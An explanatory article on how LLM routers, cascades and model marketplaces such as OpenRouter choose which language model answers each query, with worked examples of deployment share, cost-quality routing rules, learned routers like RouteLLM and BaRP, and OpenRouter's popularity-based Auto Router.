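# LLM routers, cascades and model marketplaces: how they decide which AI models get used

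## What are model routers, cascades and marketplaces, and what do they divide up?

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply, such as an answer to a question or computer code. Chat assistants and coding tools run on such models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 650 models from 85 developers by December 2025, up from about 250 models from 43 developers that January. Anyone who builds a product on language models must choose which ones will answer its users. Some builders pick one model and stay with it, while others use software that picks a model for each request. Routers and cascades are the two main designs for such software. Much of this software reaches the models through model marketplaces, which sell access to them.

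### Tokens, prices and why models differ

A query is the text that a user or a program sends to a model. Models process text as tokens, each a whole word or part of one, and sellers charge by the token. A price list usually gives one rate per million tokens for input and a higher rate for the text that the model generates. Demirer and colleagues explain that generation costs more because a model produces its answer one token at a time but can take in the whole query in a single pass. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate work before the answer, and the customer pays for those too. The cost of a query therefore depends on how much the model writes as well as on its rate.

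Prices vary widely between models. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of what AI agents can build cheaply, lists the September 2026 prices of ten current models. The cheapest is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens. The most expensive is Anthropic's Opus 5, at $5 and $25. A million queries of 500 tokens each, with answers of the same length, would cost about $310 on Qwen 3.8 Flash and $15,000 on Opus 5.

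Part of that difference reflects strength. Larger models need more computation for every token and usually do better on hard problems. Another part depends on who may sell the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so any company with suitable hardware can run the model and undercut other sellers. Others keep the weights closed and control the price. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones at the same level of measured intelligence. They also found that programmers mostly use models close to the strongest available, while people use considerably weaker ones for role-play and translation. Price is therefore a poor guide to strength, and many jobs do not need the strongest model. Builders have a commercial reason to choose a model for each query, because they can avoid overpaying for easy queries without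 failing on hard ones.

### One query, several ways to a model

Suppose a user asks an office assistant why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. In the simplest arrangement, called direct choice, the assistant's developer has written one model's name into the program, so that model answers every query and no router is involved.

A router is software that examines the query and picks one model before any model has generated an answer. It might estimate from the wording that the spreadsheet question is easy, send it to a cheap model and pass the reply to the user. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes this as a single decision that maps the query to one model from a pool. The pool, or roster, is the set of models the router may choose from. Somebody has to draw up the roster, and a model left off it gets no queries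 from that router, however good it is.

A router that decides once cannot change its choice after the model has generated an answer, as *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) points out. If the cheap model misreads the formula, the user receives the wrong answer.

A cascade instead has the cheap model answer the spreadsheet question first, then estimates whether the answer is good enough. This check may rely on the model's own confidence or on a separate scoring program. If the answer passes, the user sees it; otherwise, the cascade discards it and calls a stronger model. The cascade can therefore base its decision on an actual answer, which a router doesn't have. But the cost of a query includes every model called along the way, a point that *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) stresses. A conventional cascade also follows a fixed order, so it cannot jump to whichever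 model would suit the query best.

Engineers often combine the two designs. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) describes a system whose first stage sends hard queries straight to the strong model, which avoids paying for an answer from the weak model that the system would probably have thrown away.

### Which model answers, and which company runs it

A model marketplace offers many developers' models through one interface and one account. OpenRouter is the best known. A marketplace may contain a router, but it mostly does other work. People often call both "routing", which causes a lot of confusion.

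OpenRouter's guide describes two independent decisions, which model answers the query and which provider serves that model. A provider is a company that runs models on its servers. A model's developer may be its only provider, but several companies can run the same open model, and Demirer and colleagues found some models with more than 20 providers.

If the developer of the office assistant sends the spreadsheet question to OpenRouter and names a model, OpenRouter chooses only the provider, and by default it favours cheap ones. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* documentation gives the example of a model that provider A sells at $1 per million tokens, provider B at $2 and provider C at $3, where B has recently had outages. OpenRouter moves B to the back of the queue and weights the others by the inverse square of their price. C's weight is one ninth of A's, so A receives about 90% of the queries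 and C about 10%. This affects how much money A and C each receive, but not the model's share of usage.

The effects of the two decisions overlap somewhat. Some providers run a model in a more heavily quantized form, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. OpenRouter acknowledges that such variants can perform worse than the same model hosted elsewhere, so two users who request the same model may receive answers of different quality.

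OpenRouter chooses the model only if the developer sends the query to its Auto Router. The developer can limit which models the Auto Router considers, for instance to those from Anthropic and OpenAI. A halfway case is the fallback list, where the developer ranks several models and OpenRouter tries the next one whenever a model returns an error. This resembles a cascade, except that OpenRouter moves on when a model is down, overloaded or blocked by a content filter, rather than when an answer looks poor. Unlike in a cascade, the developer also pays only for the model that finally ran.

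Marketplace users still choose models directly by default. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) obtained OpenRouter's usage records under licence. Their paper, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, describes users as selecting the model and OpenRouter as finding a company to host it. A model's popularity on a marketplace therefore doesn't prove that any router favoured it.

### Deployment share

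What all these arrangements divide up is usage. A model's deployment share is the fraction of all usage that it handles. Let f(t) stand for the fraction of queries that belong to type t, and p(m | t) for the probability that model m receives a query of that type. Counted in requests, the share of model m is then

share(m) = Σ f(t) × p(m | t),

where the sum runs over all types of query.

In this invented example, a router chooses between two models. Small costs $0.50 per million tokens and Large costs $10. Each has a single rate for input and output tokens to keep the arithmetic simple, and both use the same number of tokens on a given query.

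| Type of query | Fraction of queries | Tokens per query | Probability that Large receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 60% | 500 | 0 |
| Summary | 30% | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Programming | 10% | 10,000 | 0.9 |

Large's share of requests is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15, or 15%. But most of the queries that reach Large are long, and each of its tokens costs twenty times as much. The figures for 1,000 queries are as follows.

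| Measure | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 850 (85%) | 150 (15%) |
| Tokens | 880,000 (46%) | 1,020,000 (54%) |
| Spending | $0.44 (4%) | $10.20 (96%) |

Small gets the large majority of requests, the two models process nearly equal numbers of tokens, and Large accounts for almost all the spending. None of these figures is the true share. The request count comes closest to what the router decided, the token count shows how much text each model processed, and spending matters most to the companies that depend on the revenue.

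Real usage shows the same kind of gap. In the week of 13 April 2026, according to Borri and colleagues, closed models on OpenRouter received 54.8% of requests and 51.6% of tokens but 84.7% of the dollars. Even the direction of a trend can depend on the measure. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the concentration of usage among model developers, measured by the sum of their squared market shares, fell by 26% in tokens but rose by 72% in dollars.

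A model's token share also depends on how many tokens it uses per query. If Large used twice as many tokens for the same 150 queries, its token share would rise from 54% to 70%, even though the router picked it no more often. This matters in practice because the public rankings on OpenRouter's website, which Demirer and colleagues call influential, order models by tokens.

Cascades complicate the count again. Suppose a cascade sends all 1,000 queries to Small first and escalates the same 150 to Large. Large still supplies 15% of the answers that users see, but it now accounts for 13% of the 1,150 calls. Small also processes another 1,020,000 tokens for answers that users never see, which lowers Large's token share to 35%. Those extra tokens add only $0.51 to the bill because Small is so cheap.

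Under this formula, a model's share can change for two unrelated reasons. The router can change the probabilities p(m | t), or users can change the mix of queries. If programming grew from 10% to 20% of queries and factual questions shrank to 50%, Large's share of requests would rise from 15% to 24% with the router unchanged. Attributing a model's growth to the router therefore requires holding the query mix constant.

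### Task quality and traits

Ideally those probabilities would depend on task quality, meaning how well an answer does what the query asked, and to a reasonable degree on cost. For the spreadsheet question, a high-quality answer finds the actual error and gives a corrected formula that works.

A model also has traits, which are stable properties other than task quality. These include how long its answers tend to be, how often it refuses requests, whether it flatters users or contradicts them, and its price. Traits and quality are sometimes hard to separate. Giving a long answer to a question that needs one is part of quality, but answering every question at length is a trait, even if some users like it.

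The distinction matters because a router chooses a model before the answer exists, so it cannot measure the answer's quality directly. It relies instead on a score built from other material, such as test results, prices or records of which answers people preferred. RouteLLM, one of the systems that Moslem and Kelleher survey, learned from people's votes between pairs of answers. If voters tend to favour confident or agreeable answers over equally correct ones, a score built on their votes can unintentionally lead the router to favour models that give such answers.

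Suppose, in the same example, that Small and Large write equally good summaries, but the router's score includes a bonus for a trait that only Large has, such as a warmer tone. If the bonus raises Large's probability of receiving a summary request from 0.2 to 0.6, its share of requests rises from 15% to 27%, although no user gets a better summary. When choosers reward something besides task quality, which models gain usage depends on what enters the scores, how much weight it has relative to quality and price, and how much usage a router decides in the first place.

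Such a shift would not alter the weights of either model. According to the survey, routing is a layer separate from the models it selects among, which their developers have trained independently. The shift would change how often users get answers from each model. If Small refused 2% of all requests and Large 8%, whatever the type of query, raising Large's share from 15% to 27% would raise the average refusal rate from 2.9% to 3.6%, even though neither model had become stricter. The models themselves would change only if a developer trained a new one or retrained an old one.

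## How does a learned router or cascade choose a model?

A learned router uses a small statistical model to predict how well each language model would answer a query. That statistical model is trained on records of earlier queries and their results, which may be people's votes, marks against an answer key or grades from another language model. The router sends more queries to language models that do well on these measures.

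### RouteLLM and the votes behind it

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) presents a router for the simplest case, a choice between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The models it used are long out of date, but the method is easy to follow and later routers share many of its parts.

Ong and colleagues took their main training data from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a query, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. After removing very short queries, they had about 65,000 votes covering 64 models. The average pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes, which was too few to compare particular models, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by their scores on the Arena leaderboard, which reflect voters' preferences. They treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. GPT-4 and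 Claude 1 counted as strong, while GPT-3.5, the open model Mixtral 8x7B and the newer Claude 2.0 and 2.1 counted as weak.

For each vote, the researchers kept the query and the winner but discarded the answers, so the router could learn on which kinds of queries strong models tend to win, but not why voters preferred the winning answer.

Ong and colleagues also tried adding labels from two other sources. They used the answer key to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to see which model had done better on about 1,500 questions. For open-ended queries, they generated Mixtral answers and had GPT-4 compare them with existing GPT-4 answers, which produced about 120,000 more labels for roughly $700. GPT-4 was grading its own answers against a competitor's, though the researchers say they followed published advice on reducing bias in such judges.

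From these labels the router learns to estimate P(strong wins | q), the probability that the strong model's answer to query q would beat the weak model's. Training adjusts the router's parameters until the recorded outcomes become as probable as possible. The operator then sets a threshold α between 0 and 1, and the router applies this rule:

send q to the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, and to the weak model otherwise.

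If α is 0.6, a query with an estimated probability of 0.7 goes to the strong model and one with 0.5 goes to the weak model. Raising α saves money by sending more queries to the weak model.

Ong and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the probability:

- Similarity-weighted ranking gives more weight to votes on past queries that resemble the new one, and computes a rating for each side from them. It needs no training in advance.
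- Matrix factorization, a technique from recommendation systems, represents each model and each query as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. The gap between two models' scores gives the win probability.
- A BERT classifier is a small neural network for reading text, which they trained further on the labels.
- The largest router was itself a language model, Llama 3 8B, which they trained to output the likely winner.

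They then measured what share of queries a router must send to GPT-4 (the November 2023 version, gpt-4-1106-preview) to close half the gap between Mixtral's average score and GPT-4's. A router that picks at random must send about 50% of queries to GPT-4 to do this, so a useful router needs to send fewer.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Best router, Arena votes only | Best router, with added labels |
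|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (160 open-ended questions, graded by a language model) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

Training on votes alone helped on MT Bench but barely helped on MMLU, and on GSM8K all four routers did worse than random choice. Ong and colleagues attribute this to how few Arena queries resemble exam questions. Adding GPT-4's verdicts improved routing on mathematics even though these were also preferences, which fits that explanation. Architecture had less predictable effects. The BERT classifier was the worst router on MT Bench when trained on votes alone, but it came close to the best when GPT-4's verdicts were added. The researchers also saw large differences between routers trained on identical data, which they could not explain.

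RouteLLM reports its largest saving, 3.66 times, on MT Bench. This is measured against choosing between the models at random, not against sending everything to GPT-4. The router sent 13% of queries to GPT-4, while random choice had to send 49% to reach the same score. That score was 8.8, or 95% of GPT-4's 9.3. Since 8.8 is halfway between the two models' scores, Mixtral alone must have scored about 8.3, which is already 89% of GPT-4's score. The savings on MMLU and GSM8K, calculated the same way, were 1.41 and 1.49 times. Running the router cost at most 0.4% of the price of a GPT-4 answer.

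Ong and colleagues also reused the trained routers on models that were not in the training data. On MT Bench, the best router closed half the gap between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus by sending only 23% of queries to Opus. For Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the figure was 21%. They infer that the routers had learned general characteristics of queries. This makes a router easy to maintain, but it also limits how much a model's own quality can affect its traffic. The operator chooses the two models, and the split then depends on how often past voters preferred strong models in general on similar queries. If a developer released a much better strong model, a router reused in this way would send it no more queries than it sent the predecessor, until someone changed the threshold or retrained the router.

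A win probability also doesn't measure how much better the winning answer is. A strong model whose answers are always very slightly better could win nearly every vote, and the router would keep choosing it at extra cost for an improvement that users hardly notice.

### The cost-quality rule

Many routers instead predict a quality score for each model on the roster and subtract a penalty for cost. For a query x, the router chooses the model i that maximises

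predicted quality of i on x − λ × predicted cost of i on x.

The number λ (lambda) is the amount of predicted quality the operator will give up to save one dollar. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) derived this rule in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* by asking which routing policy gives the highest average predicted quality without exceeding a budget for average cost per query. The best policy always has this form, and each budget has a matching λ, which the operator can find by trying values on a sample of queries.

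Suppose a router predicts a quality of 0.90 at $0.020 for a strong model and 0.86 at $0.004 for a cheap one. The strong model offers 0.04 more quality for $0.016 more, so the two tie when λ is 0.04 / 0.016 = 2.5 per dollar. At λ = 2, the strong model scores 0.90 − 0.040 = 0.860 and the cheap one scores 0.86 − 0.008 = 0.852, so the strong model gets the query. At λ = 3, the scores are 0.840 and 0.848, so the cheap model gets it.

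If the router makes the same forecast for every query of a given type, all queries of that type switch models together. The next table extends the example to three query types, all with the same two prices.

| Type of query | Fraction of queries | Predicted quality, cheap | Predicted quality, strong | λ at which the router switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 60% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.625 |
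| Summary | 30% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| Programming | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 12.5 |

At λ = 2.4, the strong model receives all the summaries and programming queries, which make up 40% of requests. At λ = 2.6, it receives only the programming queries, which make up 10%. Average predicted quality falls only from 0.920 to 0.908, but the strong model's revenue from 1,000 queries drops from $8 to $2. Raising λ from 2.6 to 12 would change nothing.

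With λ held at 2.4, the summaries would also move if the strong model's price rose by 5%, or if the router overestimated the cheap model's quality by just 0.002. In practice, forecasts usually vary from query to query, so queries switch models at different values of λ. But some routers assign a model to a whole group of queries. The first stage of *Cluster, Route, Escalate* sorts similar queries into clusters and gives each cluster to its most cost-effective model.

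To spend an exact amount, an operator can split one type of query between models. Dekoninck and colleagues show that the best policy may have to choose at random when two models tie. In the example, a budget of $0.008 per query puts λ at exactly 2.5 and pays for sending half the summaries to the strong model. Earlier routers always made the same choice for the same query, so they could only come close to the best policy.

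The cost-quality rule ranks upgrades to a more expensive model by the quality they add per dollar. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) shows that this rule is usually better than sending each query to the cheapest model that is good enough, which is how people often describe routing. In the paper's example, upgrading to the expensive model raises quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one type of query and from 0.81 to 1.00 on another, at the same extra cost. A router with a quality bar of 0.80 would upgrade only the first type, for a gain of 0.01, while the cost-quality rule would upgrade the second type first, for a gain of 0.19.

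The rule depends on the accuracy of its forecasts. Dekoninck and colleagues found that quality is harder to predict than cost and matters more to the result. A forecast can also be accurate on average and still be useless for routing. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that answers 90% of queries correctly, an expensive one that answers 99%, and a router that forecasts 0.90 for the cheap model on every query. That forecast is right on average, but it doesn't identify which 10% of queries the cheap model will get wrong. To reach 98% accuracy, the router would have to send about 89% of queries to the expensive model. Even if that model cost 25 times as much, routing would reduce the bill by only a factor of 1.12.

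Averages can also hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that fails on 1% of queries, all of them about one kind of drug interaction. A router with a target of 99% average quality could send everything to the cheap model and fail every patient who asks such a question. They suggest setting a minimum quality for each group of queries that matters, or requiring the stronger model for them.

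Whether a model gains traffic by writing shorter answers depends on how the router predicts cost. *R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formulas that several earlier routers use. Some assign each model a fixed cost, so shorter answers give it no advantage. Another, CARROT, multiplies the model's price per token by the predicted number of tokens in its answer. Under that formula, halving the length of its answers helps a model as much as halving its price, provided its quality scores don't fall.

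### Correct answers, votes and expert marks

Routers can use the same rule to choose a model but measure quality differently. Some are trained on whether models' answers were correct. IRT-Router, as Moslem and Kelleher describe it, is based on the theory of exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each query, then uses these to predict the probability of a correct answer. RouterDC represents queries and models as points in a shared space, and training moves each query towards the models that answered it correctly. To do well with either router, a model must answer similar questions correctly, and a pleasant tone doesn't help if the labels record only whether the answer matched the key.

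Few real queries have an answer key, though, and expert marking is slow and expensive. Preference labels are much easier to collect. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, examined what happens when a router trains on a mixture of the two. They write m(q) for the expensive model's average advantage on query q according to experts or an answer key, and η(q) for its average advantage according to preferences. The difference,

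Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q),

is the bias of the preference labels on that query. Suppose, on a common scale, that judges prefer the expensive model's replies about sleep by 0.3 while experts see an advantage of only 0.1. If the operator requires an advantage of 0.2 to justify the cost, a router trained on preferences would pay for the expensive model and a router trained on expert marks would not.

Collecting more preference labels does not remove this bias, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it. They compare expert and preference labels across similar queries, predict a correction Δ(q) for each preference-labelled query and add it to the label. The router then trains on the corrected labels and the expert labels. The method needs both kinds of label on the same kinds of query, so it would not work if the experts marked only factual questions and the preferences covered only advice.

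They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations whose marking criteria drew on the work of 262 physicians, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the expensive model and Gemma 3 12B as the cheap one. For the expert labels, GPT-5-mini scored each answer against the physicians' criteria. For the preference labels, it saw the two answers without the criteria and chose the better one. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same judge, not doctors with members of the public. Routers trained on a mix of the two kinds of label did little better than random choice, even with 1,000 expert labels included. The corrected routers did better, especially when expert labels were scarce.

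Developers have to do different work to score well on each kind of label. A model scores well on the physicians' criteria by covering the particular points they listed, and on preferences by giving the answer a judge prefers in a direct comparison.

### How a cascade decides whether to stop

A cascade gets the cheap model's answer first, so it doesn't have to forecast it. A deferral test then checks the answer and determines whether to return it or call a stronger model. In the simplest version, a checker scores the answer, and the cascade returns it if the score passes a threshold.

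Cascades check answers in several ways. In AutoMix, which Ong and colleagues discuss, the small model checks its own answer. Other cascades use a separate scoring model, and code can be run against a set of tests. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend automatic checks where they exist, but warn that a check may cover less than it appears to. If a small model extracts the date, account number and total from an invoice, a program can confirm that all three are present and that the date is valid, but the account number can still be wrong. For many tasks, such as judging business advice, no automatic check exists, and the cascade has to rely on another model's assessment.

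The first question for an operator is whether the cheap model's answers pass often enough to pay for it. If A is the cheap model, B the strong one and a the fraction of A's answers that pass, the average cost of a query is

cost of A + (1 − a) × cost of B.

The cascade costs less than always calling B if a, the share of queries on which A's answer passes the check, is greater than A's cost divided by B's. With the earlier prices of $0.004 for A and $0.020 for B, A must pass on more than 20% of queries. If it passes on 70%, the average cost per query is $0.010, half the cost of always calling B. These figures exclude the cost of the checker.

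Elbakoury and colleagues show that this test can mislead when a cascade has three or more models. In their example, the models cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The cheapest model's answers are accepted on only 10% of queries, below the 50% that the test requires when comparing it with the second model. But removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the second model's checker rejects the queries that the cheapest model used to handle, so they all go to the model that costs 100. Operators therefore have to compare the cost of the whole cascade with and without a given model.

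A good checker can also raise quality. If two models each answer half of all queries correctly, and their successes are unrelated, a router that cannot tell the queries apart will get 50% right however it divides them. A cascade with a perfect checker keeps the first model's correct answers and sends the rest to the second, which gets half of those right, for a total of 75%. This example, also from Elbakoury and colleagues, favors cascades, because in practice models tend to fail on the same hard queries. If the first model correctly answers all of the easy half of the traffic and none of the hard half, and the second can solve only 20% of the hard half, the cascade gets 60% right even with a perfect checker.

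Once the cheap model has answered, its cost can't be recovered, so the cascade should compare the expected improvement with the full price of the strong model. At λ = 2.5, a router choosing in advance would call the strong model if it added at least 0.04 in quality, because the price difference is $0.016. After the cheap model has run, calling the strong model costs another $0.020, so it must add at least 0.05. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that cascades that wrongly use the price difference at this stage call the strong model too often, sometimes at a loss.

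In a cascade, the training labels are those used to train the checker to recognise a good answer. If the cascade uses an automatic test instead, nothing needs training. The first model keeps its traffic only if it is cheap and its answers pass the check. If the check relies on the model's own reported confidence, a model that reports high confidence in wrong answers would keep queries that should move to the next model. A later model receives only the queries that earlier models failed, so strength on easy questions brings it no traffic.

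### When a cascade beats a router

Dekoninck and colleagues treat a cascade as a series of routing decisions. After each answer, the cascade compares stopping with every possible continuation, such as running the next model or the next two. A continuation's cost is the sum of its models' costs, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer in the sequence, with an allowance for errors in the estimates. If the next model is poor at this kind of query but the one after it is excellent, a cascade that considered only the next model would stop too early.

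This view also allows a design the researchers call cascade routing, which can start with any available model and, after each answer, either stop or move to whichever model now looks most worthwhile. A hard programming query might go straight to the strong model, while an easy-looking one starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one if the answer is bad. The researchers prove that their version is optimal for a given set of quality and cost estimates. In their experiments, it improved performance by up to 8% on RouterBench, a collection of recorded model answers for testing routers, and by 14% on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems.

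Which of the two simpler designs, routing or cascading, works better depends mainly on whether the query or the model's answer gives better information for choosing a model. Routing suits a roster of specialists, because the query itself often shows that it concerns mathematics or law, for example. Cascades suit traffic in which difficulty varies and is hard to see in advance, provided that a checker can recognise a bad answer. Dekoninck and colleagues found that without a reliable checker a cascade does badly, even with models of very different sizes. They also hold that a cascade can be worthwhile when its models are similar in size, contrary to common belief. When a query moves up a cascade, running a second model adds expense and delay, because the user has to wait for both models in turn.

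### Routers that learn only from the model they chose

Many routers train on tables that show how every model on the roster answered every query. Such tables are expensive to build and go out of date whenever a developer releases a model. In daily use, a router may get feedback on the answer from the model it chose, but not on how the other models would have done. Statisticians call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine that a gambler can learn about only by playing it.

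Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a router called BaRP under this restriction. For each query, BaRP gives every model a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It then observes that model's score and cost, and computes a reward:

reward = quality weight × score − cost weight × scaled cost.

The two weights add up to 1. The scaled cost is the actual cost divided by a cap, and anything above the cap counts as 1. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.8 and costs a quarter of the cap earns 0.4 − 0.125 = 0.275. Training makes a choice more likely for similar queries if its reward is above the recent average, and less likely if it is below. Another term in the training objective keeps the probabilities spread out, so that BaRP keeps trying models that have not done well so far. Without it, a model that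 did badly on its first few queries might never be tried again.

BaRP also takes the weights as input and trains on many combinations of them, so an operator can change the balance between quality and cost for each query without retraining. Raising the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered average cost by about 80%, and quality fell most on factual questions and MMLU.

Across all eight test sets, BaRP scored 70.8% on average, compared with 60.6% for GraphRouter, a router trained on every model's results. BaRP also cost half as much to run as GraphRouter. Always using the largest model, GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview), scored 68.5% at seven times BaRP's cost. BaRP's lead over GPT-4 is less robust than its cost saving, because the lead comes from just two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On the other six sets, BaRP and GPT-4 were within about 1.3 points of each other.

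Wei and colleagues tested BaRP on existing tables of results rather than live traffic, hiding every entry except the chosen model's. Training passed over the same queries 100 times, so BaRP could try different models on the same query, which would rarely be possible with live traffic. Moslem and Kelleher describe another approach, by Tsiourvas and colleagues, which learns from old logs in which only one model answered each query. It corrects for the fact that models were not assigned to queries at random.

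BaRP trains on the score of the chosen answer, which in these experiments came from an answer key or, for more open-ended tasks, from a GPT-4 rating. A company with live traffic would seldom have an answer key, so it would need another signal, such as users' ratings or a judge model. To gain traffic from a router like this, a model has to do well on that signal when the router chooses it, and at a low enough price. Once a model's cost passes the cap, a further price rise does not increase its penalty.

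### Routers that also choose the length of the answer

A router can pass over a strong model just because its answers tend to be long and expensive. R2-Router avoids this by choosing a model and a limit on the answer's length together. It estimates how good each model's answer would be at each of 16 limits, from 10 tokens up to the model's default length. It then applies a form of the cost-quality rule to every combination and adds an instruction such as "use at most 200 tokens" to the query it sends.

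In the earlier example, the strong and cheap models tied at λ = 2.5, each with a score of 0.85. Suppose the router can also request a shorter answer from the strong model, an option that an ordinary router does not evaluate. If that answer costs $0.007 and has a quality of 0.88, its score is 0.88 − 2.5 × 0.007 = 0.8625, so the strong model gets the query.

To train R2-Router, Xue and colleagues collected answers from 15 open models to about 31,000 queries at every length limit, cutting off any answer that ran over. Another model, Qwen3-80B, graded each answer from 0 to 1, and these grades served as the training labels. They chose Qwen3-80B from four candidates because its grades agreed best with those of 30 human experts on a sample of 500 answers, with a correlation of 0.82. R2-Router matched the quality of earlier routers at a fifth to a quarter of their cost.

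Shorter answers alone do not explain the saving. When Xue and colleagues also told the models behind two of the older routers to be concise, those routers matched the quality of the most accurate single model at about 70% of its cost, compared with 25% for R2-Router. The older routers still treated large models as expensive, so they rarely chose them, even when the answers were short.

R2-Router favors models that can do more within a length limit. A model that normally writes at length is not at a disadvantage if it can also be brief on request, but one that exceeds the limit, or puts its conclusion at the end of a long explanation, may lose the most important part of its answer.

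BEST-Route, another design that Moslem and Kelleher survey, helps small models instead. It can ask a small model for several answers to the same query and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest, if that is still cheaper than calling a large model. A small model with uneven results can do well this way, but the user benefits only to the extent that the scoring model's ratings match the real quality of the answers.

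## What do commercial routers and marketplaces say they select on?

Companies that sell routing name the factors their router weighs, such as price, speed and expected quality, but seldom explain how it measures quality or how much each factor counts. They tend to publish less than researchers who design routers, who usually disclose the scoring rule, the training labels and the list of models the router chooses from. Companies also change their methods. OpenRouter did so at least twice in 2026, so any description of its Auto Router needs a date.

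### Popularity routing at OpenRouter

OpenRouter's Auto Router chose among 19 models at the start of 2025, according to the company's *Happy New Year! Introducing a new Auto Router* (2025), and the company was testing a selection method from Not Diamond, a firm that specialises in routing. By June 2026, Not Diamond's system was choosing the model for every query. That month's version of OpenRouter's *Auto Router* guide lists query complexity, task type and model capabilities as factors, but does not explain how Not Diamond combined them. Users could set a number from 0, for the most capable model at any cost, to 10, for the cheapest, with a default of 7.

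In August 2026 OpenRouter switched to popularity routing, which sends a query to the model that other users already favour for that kind of task. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* sets out the steps:

1. A small classifier assigns the query to one of about 30 task types, such as code debugging, mathematics or customer support.
2. The router ranks models by their share of what OpenRouter's users spent on that task type over the past seven days.
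3. It keeps the models in the cost band that the user has chosen. There are five bands, from the cheapest fifth to the most expensive, and the default is the cheapest.
4. It sends the query to the highest-ranked model left and keeps the next ones as fallbacks.

OpenRouter justified this by arguing that a large and diverse group of independent people judges models better than any single expert. The router could also switch to a new model within days of users doing so. In the company's own benchmarks, the new default roughly matched or beat the old one, mostly at lower cost.

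Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers that month and found that none beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. OpenRouter ranked models by money spent, although the paper describes its router as picking the models that users call most often for a task. The two measures can produce different winners. Suppose models A and B both cost $1 per million tokens. Users send A 600 debugging queries, which use 2,000 tokens each, and send B 400 queries, which use 4,000 tokens each. Users called A more often but spent $1.20 on A and $1.60 on B, so the router would favour B. B may use more tokens because users give it harder problems or because it is wordy, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

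Ranking all models together by spending would also have favoured expensive ones because, as Borri and colleagues found, closed models take a much larger share of spending than of requests. The cost bands limit this effect, because cheap models compete mainly with other cheap models. But a band excludes cheaper models as well as more expensive ones, according to the September version of OpenRouter's *Auto Router* guide. A developer who cut a model's price far enough would therefore lose the queries of users who had chosen the higher band, even though the model had become better value.

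### How popularity routing treats the leader

Popularity routing gives the leading model extra traffic because it already leads. In this invented example, three models compete for one task type in one cost band. Users choose the model themselves for 80% of queries, and the router sends the other 20% to the leader. Every query costs the same, so shares of spending equal shares of queries.

| Model | Share of direct choices | Share of all queries |
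|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.8 × 40% + 20% = 52% |
| B | 35% | 0.8 × 35% = 28% |
| C | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |

A's lead over B is 5 points among people who chose for themselves, but 24 points overall.

How B can overtake A depends on which spending the ranking counts. If it counts only direct choices, B just has to pass A among people who choose a model themselves. Suppose B rises three points to 38% of direct choices and A falls three points to 37%. Once the seven-day ranking catches up, the router sends its 20% of all queries to B. B's share of all queries then rises by 22.4 points, from 28% to 50.4%, and A's falls by the same amount, from 52% to 29.6%.

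If the ranking also counts queries that the router assigned, A keeps a head start of 20 points. B overtakes only when

0.8 × B's direct share > 0.8 × A's direct share + 20 points,

which means that B must lead by more than 20 / 0.8 = 25 points of direct choice. With C still at 25%, B would need more than half of all direct choices, and A would have to fall below a quarter. If the router handles a fraction r of the traffic, the required lead is r / (1 − r). That is about 11 points when r is 10% and 67 points when r is 40%. At 50%, no challenger could ever overtake.

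The 25-point threshold rests on an assumption, because OpenRouter does not say whether auto-routed queries counted towards its rankings. OpenRouter calculates task shares from a sample of requests over seven days, according to its *Task classification market share* documentation, and leaves private models and traffic under zero-data-retention rules out of its public rankings, according to its *Data API* guide. Neither document mentions auto-routed queries. If they did count, the ranking would partly reflect the router's own earlier choices, which would weaken the company's argument about independent judgements.

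The real router also had roughly 30 task types and five bands, so a model could lead in debugging and trail in customer support. A competing model could start by winning one task type in one band.

### What the Auto Router selects on now

By November 2026 OpenRouter had replaced this method too. In its current guide, OpenRouter describes a fast "decision model" that rates eleven aspects of each query. These include the kind of task, its difficulty, whether speed matters, whether the task requires vision or knowledge of a codebase, and whether a bigger model or more reasoning would help. The router weighs these ratings against live prices, benchmark results and the state of the prompt cache, then picks a model and a level of reasoning effort.

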